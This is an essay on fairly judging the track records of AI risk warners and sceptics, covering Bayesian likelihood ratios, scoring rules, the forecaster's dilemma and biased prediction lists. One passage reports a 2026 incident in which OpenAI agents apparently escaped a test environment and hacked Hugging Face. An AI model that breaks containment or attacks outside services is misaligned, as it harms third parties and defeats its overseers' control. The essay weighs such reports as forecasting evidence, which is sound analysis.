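# How to judge the track record of AI risk warnings fairly

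## What a track-record argument claims

Warnings that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, are older than today's AI systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the physicist Stephen Hawking repeated it regularly, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* lists all of them to show that little of the alarm of 2026 was new. Critics have long answered that the danger is exaggerated.

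A track-record argument is an argument that a claim about AI risk deserves more or less belief because of how earlier forecasts by its proponents or opponents turned out. A warner is someone who publicly forecasts serious or catastrophic harm from AI, and a sceptic is someone who publicly disputes such forecasts. Both sides now make track-record arguments, drawing on more than a decade of forecasts.

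Here are three track-record arguments from 2026. In March, Casey Mock, who writes the newsletter Tomorrow's Mess, called the forecasts of the "doomer community" "nearly without exception, wrong". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted this with approval in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker published an open letter in late September, and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that Pinker seemed to have thought further gains in intelligence implausible at each new level of GPT, OpenAI's series of language models. In November, the political writer Richard Hanania granted that people who forecast fast progress in AI "have clearly been correct", but asked where the economic growth and job losses were.

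### Five premises

A list of failed forecasts is not by itself a reason to trust the forecaster less about the next one. Several other claims must also hold, and people who argue from track records seldom state them. Dylan Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, shows more of his reasoning than most. He is a former journalist who now works for the grant-maker once called Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI safety. In 2015 he went to an effective altruism conference and came away worried that the movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, was wasting itself on a technology that did not exist. He now thinks he was plainly wrong, and he trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI back then "much, much more". That inference is good only if five things are true.

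- The record is complete. Matthews cites the forecasts for 2025 by Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two analysts of AI, and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 report by Leopold Aschenbrenner. All of them did well. He also links to a study of the Extropians, a futurist group whose speculations went badly wrong, but only as a caution about method. What he would need is the denominator: all the predictions the community made, hits and misses alike, out of which someone picked the ones on show.

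- The record belongs to the people in question. The researchers who impressed Matthews in 2015 are not the forecasters whose numbers he cites, and he says himself that the community contains a vast amount of disagreement.

- Whoever marked the record did so fairly. Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews puts the likely figure at $650–700 billion. That is a hit on direction and a miss of 20% or more on the amount. Cotra and Wildeford expected AI companies to earn much less than they did. Matthews is lenient here because nearly everyone else was further off, which is reasonable, provided that sceptics who land equally close get the same leniency.

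- The record reflects skill. Model quality, spending and revenue all rose together. A person who made one good guess in 2015, that AI would improve quickly, could have collected a decade of correct answers from it.

- The record bears on the claim at issue. Knowing how much companies will spend on data centres is some way from knowing whether their products will kill anyone. Matthews is careful on this point. A forecast of 30% annual economic growth would have met with his outright dismissal in 2015; today it meets with "extreme skepticism", and he still thinks it unlikely.

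He calls the whole argument "a blunt heuristic", which seems right. Arguments against the warners and against the sceptics need the same five premises. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* is an example of the second kind. In it, Luu goes through the forecasts of the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had seen, having earlier done the same for well-known futurists and found them generally wrong. Judging any such argument means testing the premises one at a time, and each later step tests one of them. If a premise fails, the record no longer supports the conclusion, though there may be other reasons to believe it.

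### What people forecast

"Predictions about AI" covers four kinds of claim, and a person can be good at one and hopeless at another.

Capability forecasts are about what AI systems will be able to do. Marcus made a sceptical one in the summer of 2025, when he drafted a list of the weaknesses of large language models, including illegal chess moves, invented facts and poor causal reasoning. He wrote that expecting solutions to all of them within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". The longer period ends in the summer of 2028. Forecasts like this are the easiest to check because people can test the system directly.

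Forecasts of behaviour concern what AI systems will do without being told to, or after being told not to. People who warn about AI risk have long argued that a machine can be deadly without malice. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* raises that argument alongside a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped a test environment, coordinated with one another and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, told Yascha Mounk that the company had switched off its own safety controls, that the thousand agents were one program working on a thousand problems in parallel, and that the "breakout" was a failure of a badly built test. The two accounts agree on who attacked whom but leave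 open whether the incident counts as a correct prediction, so forecasts of behaviour are harder to score than forecasts of capability.

Then there are economic and social effects, such as growth, unemployment and changes in daily life, which is where Hanania sees the gap. AI companies' revenue and their spending on data centres are easy to mistake for such effects, but they measure how the industry is doing. A forecaster could get both right and still be quite wrong about jobs or national income.

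The last kind is catastrophe, which is what the dispute is mainly about. People in the field call the probability of such a catastrophe "p(doom)". Prospect reported that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, and that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that estimate "not unreasonable". Alexander's own figures have ranged from one in five to one in three, according to Pinker (2026) in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Alexander also helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 with two endings, in one of which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

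Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the RAND Corporation, says in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that these numbers are "better understood as prophecies", not forecasts. He argues that each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. He has a point, and nobody should read the numbers as measured frequencies. But very low estimates have the same problem, since a confident "one in a million" also depends on untestable assumptions.

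Nobody can have a record of correct extinction forecasts, so every record people cite in this debate consists of forecasts about capability, behaviour or effects. Anyone who cites one has to extrapolate from those forecasts to catastrophe.

Sceptics differ among themselves along the same lines. Progress sceptics doubt that AI will become very capable, while danger sceptics doubt that capable AI will be catastrophic. Marcus is a progress sceptic, but he wants society to work much harder on AI safety because he thinks even ten or twenty years is not long. Kaplan is a danger sceptic. He has suggested that something like artificial general intelligence, AI with the broad competence of a human, may already exist, but he considers extinction by AI about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow.

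Pinker has been sceptical about both AI progress and AI danger, and he has changed his mind only about progress. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in September 2026, in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, that he admits he underestimated how capable language models would become but still considers the extinction risk overblown. That mistake counts against his progress scepticism. It counts against his danger scepticism only to the extent that it relied on AI staying weak. Kaplan's danger scepticism does not rely on that at all, so new models, however impressive, would not count against it.

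### The tools

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if its rival is. If the claim starts at a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, a ratio of 2 raises it to odds of 2 to 9, or about 18%. A ratio of 1 leaves it at 10%, and a ratio of one half lowers it to about 5%.

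In a track-record argument, the new evidence is usually that someone has issued a warning, and that person's record provides an estimate of the likelihood ratio of their warnings. Suppose a woman considers 100 possible dangers, of which 10 are real, and warns about 8 of the real ones and 36 of the 90 harmless ones. She is twice as likely to warn when the danger is real (80%) as when it is not (40%), so each of her warnings has a likelihood ratio of 2 and should raise a listener's belief that the danger is real from 10% to 18%.

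Of her 44 warnings, 36 were false alarms. A critic could truthfully say that her warnings are usually wrong, but ignoring them for that reason would discard useful information. A sceptic who called all 100 of the same dangers harmless would be right 90 times, but his reassurance would have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, because he would offer it whether or not a danger was real. These numbers are made up and are not evidence about actual warners or sceptics, but they show why counting only correct warnings and false alarms is not enough. The count also has to include the real dangers the person didn't warn about and the harmless ones they correctly let pass.

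The starting figure of 10% is a base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind happen in general. The past cases used to calculate it, here the 100 dangers, are the reference class. The choice of class can decide the answer. *Red-teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats the critics' point that the base rate of human extinction is zero, and adds that this is only mild comfort. The rate is zero if the class is our own species' past, but high if the class is all species that have ever lived, since most of them are extinct. Neither class contains a species that built machines cleverer than itself, so both rates need a good deal of adjustment before they are much use for judging AI risk.

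Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives each of fifty events a 20% probability and about ten of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

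Scoring rules measure calibration and usefulness together. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% contributes (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 to the average if the event does not happen and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it does. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

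The Brier score has a further property that makes it suitable for judging people. Suppose that the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster states q. The average score works out as

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast. The first is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. Honest forecasters therefore score best on average, and exaggerating a danger or playing it down makes the expected score worse. If the true chance is 20%, an honest forecaster averages 0.16, one who says 0% averages 0.20, and one who says 50% averages 0.25.

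The logarithmic score has the same property. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. Saying 20% scores 0.22 if the event fails to happen and 1.61 if it happens. The two rules treat very small probabilities differently. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", which could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million. If a "preposterous" event then took place, the Brier scores for these two readings would be nearly equal (0.98 and 1.00), while the logarithmic scores would be 4.6 and 13.8. A forecast of 0% would get an infinitely bad logarithmic score. Since so much of the argument over catastrophe is about how small the probability is, the choice of rule matters more here than it does for elections or the weather.

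The logarithmic score is also connected to Bayes' rule, because the difference between two people's scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Suppose a warner gives a large cyberattack by an AI system a 20% chance within the year, and a sceptic gives it 1%. If the attack happens, the likelihood ratio is 20 in favour of the warner's view (0.20 divided by 0.01). If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.81 (0.80 divided by 0.99), which slightly favours the sceptic. Someone who began at even odds between the two views should put 95% on the warner's after an attack, and 45% on it after a year without one.

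## Collecting every prediction, including the forgotten ones

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives fifty dangers a 20% chance each, and ten of them happen. A critic could accurately list forty times she raised an alarm and nothing happened, and an admirer could accurately list ten disasters she warned about. Neither list is evidence of her skill, because both compilers chose their entries by outcome. Judging her requires all fifty forecasts, and the lists people cite in arguments about AI are rarely complete.

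### The forecaster's dilemma

People scrutinize forecasts of disaster most just after a disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that if people judge forecasters only after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a good strategy. They call this the forecaster's dilemma.

Suppose disaster strikes a country in 5 years out of 100. Every year, an honest forecaster puts the chance at 5%, an alarmist says 90%, and a complacent forecaster says 0%. Their average Brier scores (lower is better) depend on which years the judge looks at.

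| Forecast every year | 5 disaster years | 95 quiet years | All 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.05 |

In the disaster years the alarmist beats the honest forecaster, scoring 0.01 to 0.90 (lower is better). Over the whole century the alarmist loses, scoring 0.77 to 0.05. A judge who looks only at the quiet years will rank first the colleague who says 0%, who may never have thought about the matter. That colleague also scores almost the same as the honest forecaster over the full century, though their logarithmic scores would be far apart.

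Some collections of AI predictions include only missed dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is like counting only the quiet years. Others include only cases where experts called some feat impossible shortly before a machine managed it, which is like counting only the disaster years.

The judge doesn't have to ignore the other years completely for this to do damage. If the true chance of disaster is p, and the audience gives each disaster year w times the weight of a quiet year, then the forecast with the best expected Brier score is

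q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

This is the yes-or-no version of a general formula in Lerch and colleagues' paper. With equal weights (w = 1), the best forecast is the honest one. With p = 5% and an audience that remembers disasters nineteen times as well as quiet years, the best forecast is 50%. If the audience instead remembers failed alarms nineteen times as well, it is about 0.3%. Forecasters who care about their reputations therefore have a reason to exaggerate risks to the first audience and understate them to the second.

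Lerch and colleagues also ran a simulation with 10,000 observations. One forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance, and another always gave the long-run average. A third, whom they called the extremist, took the best possible forecast and added a large constant to it. Over all the observations, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, about ten times that of the best forecaster (0.67). On the largest 5% of observations, the extremist had the lowest error of the three, 1.61 against 2.12 and 4.30. The extremist's advantage on the largest observations disappeared when they made the quantity much easier to predict. AI catastrophe is hard to predict, so people who argue about it should expect the full effect.

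Careful experts can be punished for not issuing a warning. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter because they had not warned the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists in 2015.

The same thing happens with real forecasts. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a European physics-based weather model with three AI models on the record heat, cold and wind of 2022. When scored only on the places and times where a record fell, the physics model generally came first. It missed 47% of the heat records, while the AI models missed 70% to 82%. But it also forecast heat records about one and a half times as often as they occurred, and 65% of those forecasts were false alarms. On a score that counts false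 alarms, it did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer range.

That second score is also slanted, since it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. Biegert and colleagues concluded that the four models had roughly the same information about extremes and differed mainly in how readily they forecast one. Some warners and sceptics may differ in the same way. If so, listing only misses or only false alarms will make one of them look far more knowledgeable than the other.

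The remedy is to group cases by forecast, not by outcome. Tichy (2023) explains why in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, using the example of a supermarket. A manager who checks the forecasts for items that sold nothing on a given day will find that they were all too high, because nobody can forecast negative sales. The forecasts may still have been perfect. The manager should instead take all the items with a forecast of about ten sales and check whether they sold ten on average. For disasters, that means taking every year given a 10% chance of a financial crisis and checking whether a crisis occurred in about one in ten of them.

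### What one example proves

Many people argue from a single case. For example, they say that people once feared coffee and it turned out to be fine, so AI will be fine too. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has compared fear of AI doom to fear of coffee, and Scott Alexander has rebutted this kind of argument, which he calls "coffeepocalypse".

Alexander looks for a version of the argument that works. It might be an existence proof that fears are sometimes baseless, but that refutes only the few people who are 100% certain that AI is dangerous. Or it might be meant to remind listeners of other moral panics, such as those over marijuana or violent video games. Then the arguer would have to show that baseless panics are more common than dangers people ignored, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Alexander doubts that anyone has done that count, or could.

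It might also be ordinary evidence, one item among many, and then its weight depends on how the arguer found it. He compares this to someone saying that Russia will beat Ukraine because Russia has good tanks. A person who went looking for points in Russia's favour was bound to find one, so a listener learns almost nothing from hearing about the tanks. If the person had come across the tanks without looking for anything in particular, the listener would learn a little.

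Likelihood ratios make this exact. Imagine that there have been 100 scares about new technologies, and that one person believes 90 were baseless while another believes only 30 were. If a scare drawn at random turns out to be baseless, the likelihood ratio is 3 in favour of the first person (0.90 divided by 0.30). If someone sets out to find a baseless scare, they will find one whoever is right, so the ratio is 1. A longer list doesn't help much, because a determined searcher could find twenty baseless scares, with references, in either case. Only a list of more than thirty would show that the second person was wrong.

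Alexander admits that his own side does the same thing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. Alexander had thought this was a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. He now concedes that a hostile reader could summarize the argument as "one thing was possible, so superintelligent AI is possible", which is no better than the argument from coffee. Rutherford's mistake does refute the claim that eminent scientists are always right when they call something impossible.

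Even the warnings about coffee had some basis. Kings and queens feared that people would plot revolutions in coffee houses, and people did organise in them before the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution. One blogger reviewed the usual examples and argued that the warners had mostly been right. He said that television and the internet did damage people's ability to read complex works, machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make elites worse at reciting poems from memory. He granted that the warners had got many details wrong and that the benefits had outweighed the harms.

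A commenter replied that this list is selective too, since people had predicted that the Rapture would come the month before, that legalising gay marriage would lead to legalising bestiality, and that Dungeons & Dragons would lead to Satanism. The commenter thought that only an unbiased sample could answer sceptics who claim that humans tend to overestimate the threat from new things. That is right, but the blogger was disputing the common impression that doomsayers are always wrong, and a few good counterexamples are enough for that.

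### Lists people have made

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is the most orderly of the recent collections. The Living Library, a digest of work on governance, credits it to Patrick Grady. The archive has 37 records, the earliest from 1958. According to its *Methodology & scope* page, an entry needs a speaker with an identifiable role in AI, a specific year or short window, and a quotation with a traceable source. Those rules are sensible, and Grady's stated purpose is neither ridicule nor vindication.

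The archive labels each entry either "Closed (falsified)" or "Open", so it has no label for a prediction that came true. The closed entries therefore have a failure rate of 100%, however often AI researchers were right. The archive is useful as a catalogue of mistakes, but readers can't use it to work out how often people who forecast AI are wrong.

Its four categories are AGI, superintelligence, the singularity, and jobs and society, and most of the entries are predictions of when some capability would arrive. That means it isn't a catalogue of failed warnings either, though people may well use it as one. Many of the speakers were enthusiasts. Herbert Simon said in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and the investor Masayoshi Son said in 2017 that computers would pass humans on IQ tests within one year. Failures like these count against people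 who expected fast progress, including some who warned about AI, but few of the failed predictions were that AI would do something terrible.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. One weakness is that the report's team chooses what to predict and grades its own work. Still, readers can see the whole record, which a list of only the 23 misses or only the 33 hits would misrepresent.

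*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, in the political magazine Palladium, has a looser list. It names nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and AI as ways in which technology was supposed to destroy civilisation, and notes that civilisation is still here. Its only inclusion rule is that a fear had to be popular. That rule isn't neutral, because it excludes the nineteenth-century "coal question", the worry that industry would end when the coal did, which only intellectuals cared about. The article also credits some writers of the 1920s and 1930s with foreseeing the bombing of cities, so its list of failures includes a partial success. It rightly notes that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which readers should evaluate separately.

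Compilers can also leave out predictions by accident. When one person posted a list of forecasts that AGI would come soon, a reader asked why it had none that AGI would take a long time. He replied that those hadn't stuck in his mind, perhaps because he saw long timelines as the default, and then added two sceptics to the list. Forecasts that nothing much will happen are easy to forget, even when they are bold, precise and wrong. This especially affects the sceptics' record, since much of it consists of such forecasts.

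In 2025 a writer who shares the warners' fears kept reading that the AI safety community had "cried wolf", but the accusations she had collected didn't cite any actual predictions. So she asked on Twitter for specific forecasts of AI catastrophe that had since proved false. None of the replies met her bar, which she admitted was high. Some people pointed to OpenAI's delay in releasing its language model GPT-2, but OpenAI had worried about misinformation and other misuse, not the end of the world. Others sent a think tank's proposal for strict rules on models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, a threshold so low that companies had already passed it. She thought the threshold was a mistake, but she counted the proposal as a policy recommendation, not a prediction. The best candidate was a claim, attributed to the protest group StopAI, that every model above a similar threshold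 risked causing extinction. She found the attribution plausible but could not verify it.

She explained that her failure to find anything proved little, because most of her followers agreed with her about AI and fewer than 10,000 people saw the request. Old predictions are also easily missed this way, as the archive shows, because people who answer a call on social media send what they remember. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. The thirty years ran out in 2023, so his prediction is close to what she had asked for. She also wrote that Yudkowsky had repeatedly refused to say when superintelligence would arrive, but in 2001 he guessed that self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. That forecast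 failed, although it was about arrival rather than catastrophe.

Her strict standard is defensible if it also applies to successful predictions. If only a specific, checkable forecast of catastrophe can count as a false alarm, then only a specific, checkable forecast can count as a warning that came true. This standard excludes most of the alleged false alarms, along with many of the successes the warners claim.

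Luu shows how to check a list that somebody else made. A Reddit post had listed failed predictions by Ed Zitron, the AI sceptic whose record Luu marked. An enthusiast for faster AI progress had posted it on a forum for like-minded people, and Luu suspected cherry-picking. Luu therefore asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without asking for right or wrong ones, read or skimmed the posts it linked to, and rejected some of its interpretations. The Reddit list turned out to be fairly representative, but at least one entry was unfair. It had Zitron predicting that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. He had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu left that forecast out of the count because a company that spends more than it earns can hardly avoid one or the other. ChatGPT may have missed some predictions, so Luu could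 use its list to check the Reddit post but not to count every prediction Zitron had made.

### How to assemble a list

The compiler has to make the following choices before looking at any outcomes, and write them down.

1. Choose the people by a rule that has nothing to do with how their forecasts fared. Everyone who signed a particular open letter would do, or every AI researcher whom a particular newspaper quoted about the future of AI in a given year. "People who were famously wrong" would not.

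2. Choose the sources, and then read all of them. Magnus (2026), in *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI*, is an example. Magnus is an AI assistant that belongs to the writer Daniel Miessler. After somebody claimed that Miessler had made two wild statements about AI in 2023, it searched more than 3,000 of his posts and 500 newsletters for every prediction he had made about AI since 2016. It graded its own maker, which it disclosed, and a reader may discount the grades while still finding the list useful. When there is too much material to read, a random sample is the next best thing. In the discussion of *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about automating this work, one commenter asked for either a database with the exact wording of each statement or a large random sample.

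3. Set the dates by when people made their forecasts and not by when the forecasts came due. Every forecast of AGI by 2025 has now come due, while forecasts of AGI by 2040 are still open. A list of expired forecasts will therefore contain too many people who expected things to happen soon, and too few who expected them later. It is better to take everything from, say, 2010 to 2020, and to report how many of the forecasts are still open.

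4. Define what counts as a forecast. The definition has to cover statements that something will not happen as well as statements that it will, and it has to be the same for warners and sceptics. Ideally the person who applies it doesn't know the outcomes. With AI that is hardly possible, because everyone knows that humanity is still here, so a second person should apply the rule independently and the two should compare their lists.

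5. Keep the rejects, with reasons. Luu dropped claims that nobody could ever prove false and claims that were bound to come true. Both decisions are reasonable, but a compiler who made them in secret could improve or ruin anybody's record. If the reasons are public, a reader who disagrees can put the entries back and count again.

Most published lists come without any account of these choices, so a reader has to look for signs that the compiler never made them.

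- All the entries turned out the same way. People who make many real forecasts get some right and some wrong.

- There is no figure for how many predictions the compiler looked at. "Twelve failed predictions" means one thing out of fifteen and another out of four hundred.

- Each person appears once, with one quotable sentence. This usually means that the compiler searched for the sentence and not the person.

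- Nobody on the list predicts that something won't happen.

- The rule for inclusion contains the verdict, as in "failed predictions" or "times the experts were surprised". A word like "notable" can have the same effect less openly, because a prediction often becomes notable by going badly wrong or spectacularly right.

- The quotations are short and the links go to other lists. Compilers copy from one another, so five lists may contain one person's selection.

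A list with several of these faults may still be accurate in every entry, and it is a reasonable place to look for predictions that deserve a proper check. But however long it is, it is very weak evidence about how reliable warners or sceptics are, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

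## Deciding whose prediction it was

A critic can describe every prediction on a list accurately and still attribute them to the wrong person or group. In arguments about AI, the track record being judged is usually that of one person, very often Yudkowsky, or of a movement, such as "the doomers" or "the sceptics".

A person's record helps determine how far to defer to them, meaning how much to shift one's own opinion just because they hold theirs. It has little bearing on claims that other people hold for their own reasons. A movement's record is evidence about the methods and assumptions its members share. But a movement has no record until somebody sets a rule for membership, before checking how the forecasts turned out, and chooses a way to combine the forecasts of members who disagree.

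### Yudkowsky's record

The fullest discussion of a single person's track record began with *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022) by Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher. Garfinkel wrote it after Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. He gave six examples of what he saw as Yudkowsky's overconfidence.

1. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to cause human extinction by default.
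2. In 2001 he thought that his own small team could build the self-improving AI that he expected by about 2010. The team also planned a new programming language, Flare, for the job.
3. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a few programmers with little computing power to hit on an insight and write a program that would improve itself and soon take over the world. People call this sudden jump "FOOM".
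4. By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50% and wrote as if the arguments were nearly decisive. Garfinkel thinks they had large gaps.
5. In the mid-2010s he relied on "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem about rational choice and draw conclusions about how advanced AI will behave. Later critics argued that little or nothing follows.
6. He had not, as far as Garfinkel knew, publicly taken these mistakes into account.

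Garfinkel treats only the nanotechnology and 2001 forecasts as clear failures. He thought the 2008 forecast was very likely to fail too, because recent progress in AI had needed huge amounts of computing power and data. The next two examples are about how strong an argument was, and the last is about Yudkowsky's attitude. So the list has two resolved predictions, and Yudkowsky made both more than twenty years before Garfinkel wrote.

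Garfinkel argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky on the size of the risk any more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He still estimated the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low to mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

He also said that his examples were "cherry-picked" and that a full review would surely look better. He later explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists some years earlier and come away with the impression that a dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He wrote down the first examples that came to mind, and called them cherry-picked because he couldn't show they were representative. He thought publishing them was fair because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes.

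A list made this way is almost useless for estimating how often Yudkowsky is wrong. It is more useful for challenging the belief Garfinkel kept encountering, that Yudkowsky's record was exceptionally good, because newcomers who believed this tended not to know about his misses.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that the title implied a balanced analysis of how much to defer to Yudkowsky, while the post listed only negatives. Garfinkel answered that he had chosen a bland title to keep tempers down and, correctly, that the introduction and headings made it clear the post covered only negatives. But he conceded that he had not done enough to support his main claim about deference, because he never weighed Yudkowsky's misses against his long experience and early insight.

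Habryka also objected that Yudkowsky had long since disowned his early work. He compared the nanotechnology forecast to a high-school essay and to beliefs he himself had held as a teenager, such as that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within the year. Garfinkel didn't accept the comparison, because few people of that age start an organisation to deal with the danger they foresee, and because the forecast closely resembled the one Yudkowsky was making in 2022. Another commenter pointed out that disowning a forecast does not erase it from one's record. Twenty years of further work are still a good reason to give it less weight.

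The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that for people who break new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most people without embarrassing misses never made any big claims. He recommended correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then giving the corrected view a good deal of weight. Garfinkel replied that whether Yudkowsky is unusually innovative and whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight are separate questions. He noted that the first person to take the covid lab-leak theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge today of whether it is true.

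Garfinkel is right that these are separate questions, and the probabilities do matter. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave the example of work on preventing extinction by a pandemic. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, that work matters in only one world out of 10,000, so it has 1/10,000 of the value it would otherwise have. If the chance of doom is below 50%, the work loses less than half its value. Ngo's argument is a good reason to read Yudkowsky, but it gives little support for adopting his estimate of the chance of doom.

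Someone also brought up Nate Soares, who came to AI safety much later than Yudkowsky and is about as pessimistic. Soares didn't make Yudkowsky's mistakes in 1999. But someone pointed out in reply that Soares was the director of Yudkowsky's institute and was unlikely to have got the job if he disagreed, so his agreement adds little independent support.

Yudkowsky judges his own record much more favourably. He has claimed that, judging by later events, he "came off better than Robin Hanson" in their 2008 debate, and that his early view of the importance of artificial general intelligence held up better than the views of effective altruists outside his influence. Garfinkel lists the same debate among the failures. Neither debater wrote down in 2008 what would count as winning. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has argued with Yudkowsky for years, thinks events have looked more like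 Hanson's picture in being gradual and spread across many developers, but that Hanson's dates look bad. The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks that short, general programs that succeed in one field after another, given enough computing power, look much more like Yudkowsky's picture.

A month before Garfinkel's post, the pseudonymous Jotto999 (2022) had argued in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky had no forecasting record. Jotto999 compared him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession without saying when, then takes credit each time the market falls. Jotto999 held that to earn prestige, forecasts must be public beforehand, clear enough that people agree on whether the event happened, expressed in numbers, and numerous enough to rule out a fluke. Yudkowsky mocked the forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus for updating slowly and predictably,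 but didn't enter forecasts of his own that anyone could compare with theirs. He called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", though he conceded that his behaviour implied a median date well before 2050. Jotto999 gave him credit for making bets, including one with Christiano.

One critic pointed out that Jotto999 had applied this strict standard to Yudkowsky's claim of a good record, then shared Garfinkel's list arguing that the record was bad, which was also unscored. Jotto999 replied that Garfinkel's list wasn't a forecasting record either, but that when somebody boasts of foresight, it is fair to point out things they seem to have got wrong. That seems acceptable as long as people who warn about AI risk may do the same to sceptics who boast. As a reader commented under Jotto999's post, few people in the community have a significant forecasting record, although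 the community does much better than most.

Yudkowsky made two clearly wrong early predictions, took part in a debate whose outcome is disputed, and judged early, when few others did, that AI would matter enormously. This record is enough reason to distrust his near-certainty, but not to ignore him. It is no reason to trust or distrust people who reached their own estimates without him.

### Verdicts on whole movements

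Mock's claim that the forecasts of the "doomer community" were "nearly without exception, wrong" is much broader than Garfinkel's and has much less support. The passage Marcus quotes from Mock contains no list of forecasts. In it, Mock mainly complains that the warners treated politics as predictable and never considered what would happen when officials like Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, got hold of a technology they had been told was the hinge of history. That may be a fair criticism of their political judgement, but failing to foresee something is different from making a wrong forecast.

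It is also unclear whom Mock means. *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (New Savanna, 2026) reproduces the opening of his essay, which blames "the AI safety community", the world that produced Anthropic, even though Anthropic disavows the label. Mock gives the period as at least the last three years, and the blogger inserts that it was much longer. If the community includes Anthropic's founders, its record includes a major correct prediction. Yudkowsky has credited Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, with predicting that simply making neural networks bigger would produce something like GPT-2 and GPT-3. Cotra and Wildeford, whose forecasts for 2025 Matthews praised, would probably belong to the community too. A rule that excluded all of them might make "nearly without exception" accurate, but only because it had been designed to do so.

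Marcus gives one example of his own, a tweet by the physicist Max Tegmark, which he calls absurd and "perhaps not representative of all doomers" but typical of what he has heard from many. He targets a narrower group than Mock does, people who say that AGI is near, and many warners don't make that forecast about capability. Much of his essay makes a separate charge, that the warners' talk made AI companies rich and governments greedy for their products. That wouldn't show the warnings were wrong, since people can make a real danger worse by talking about it.

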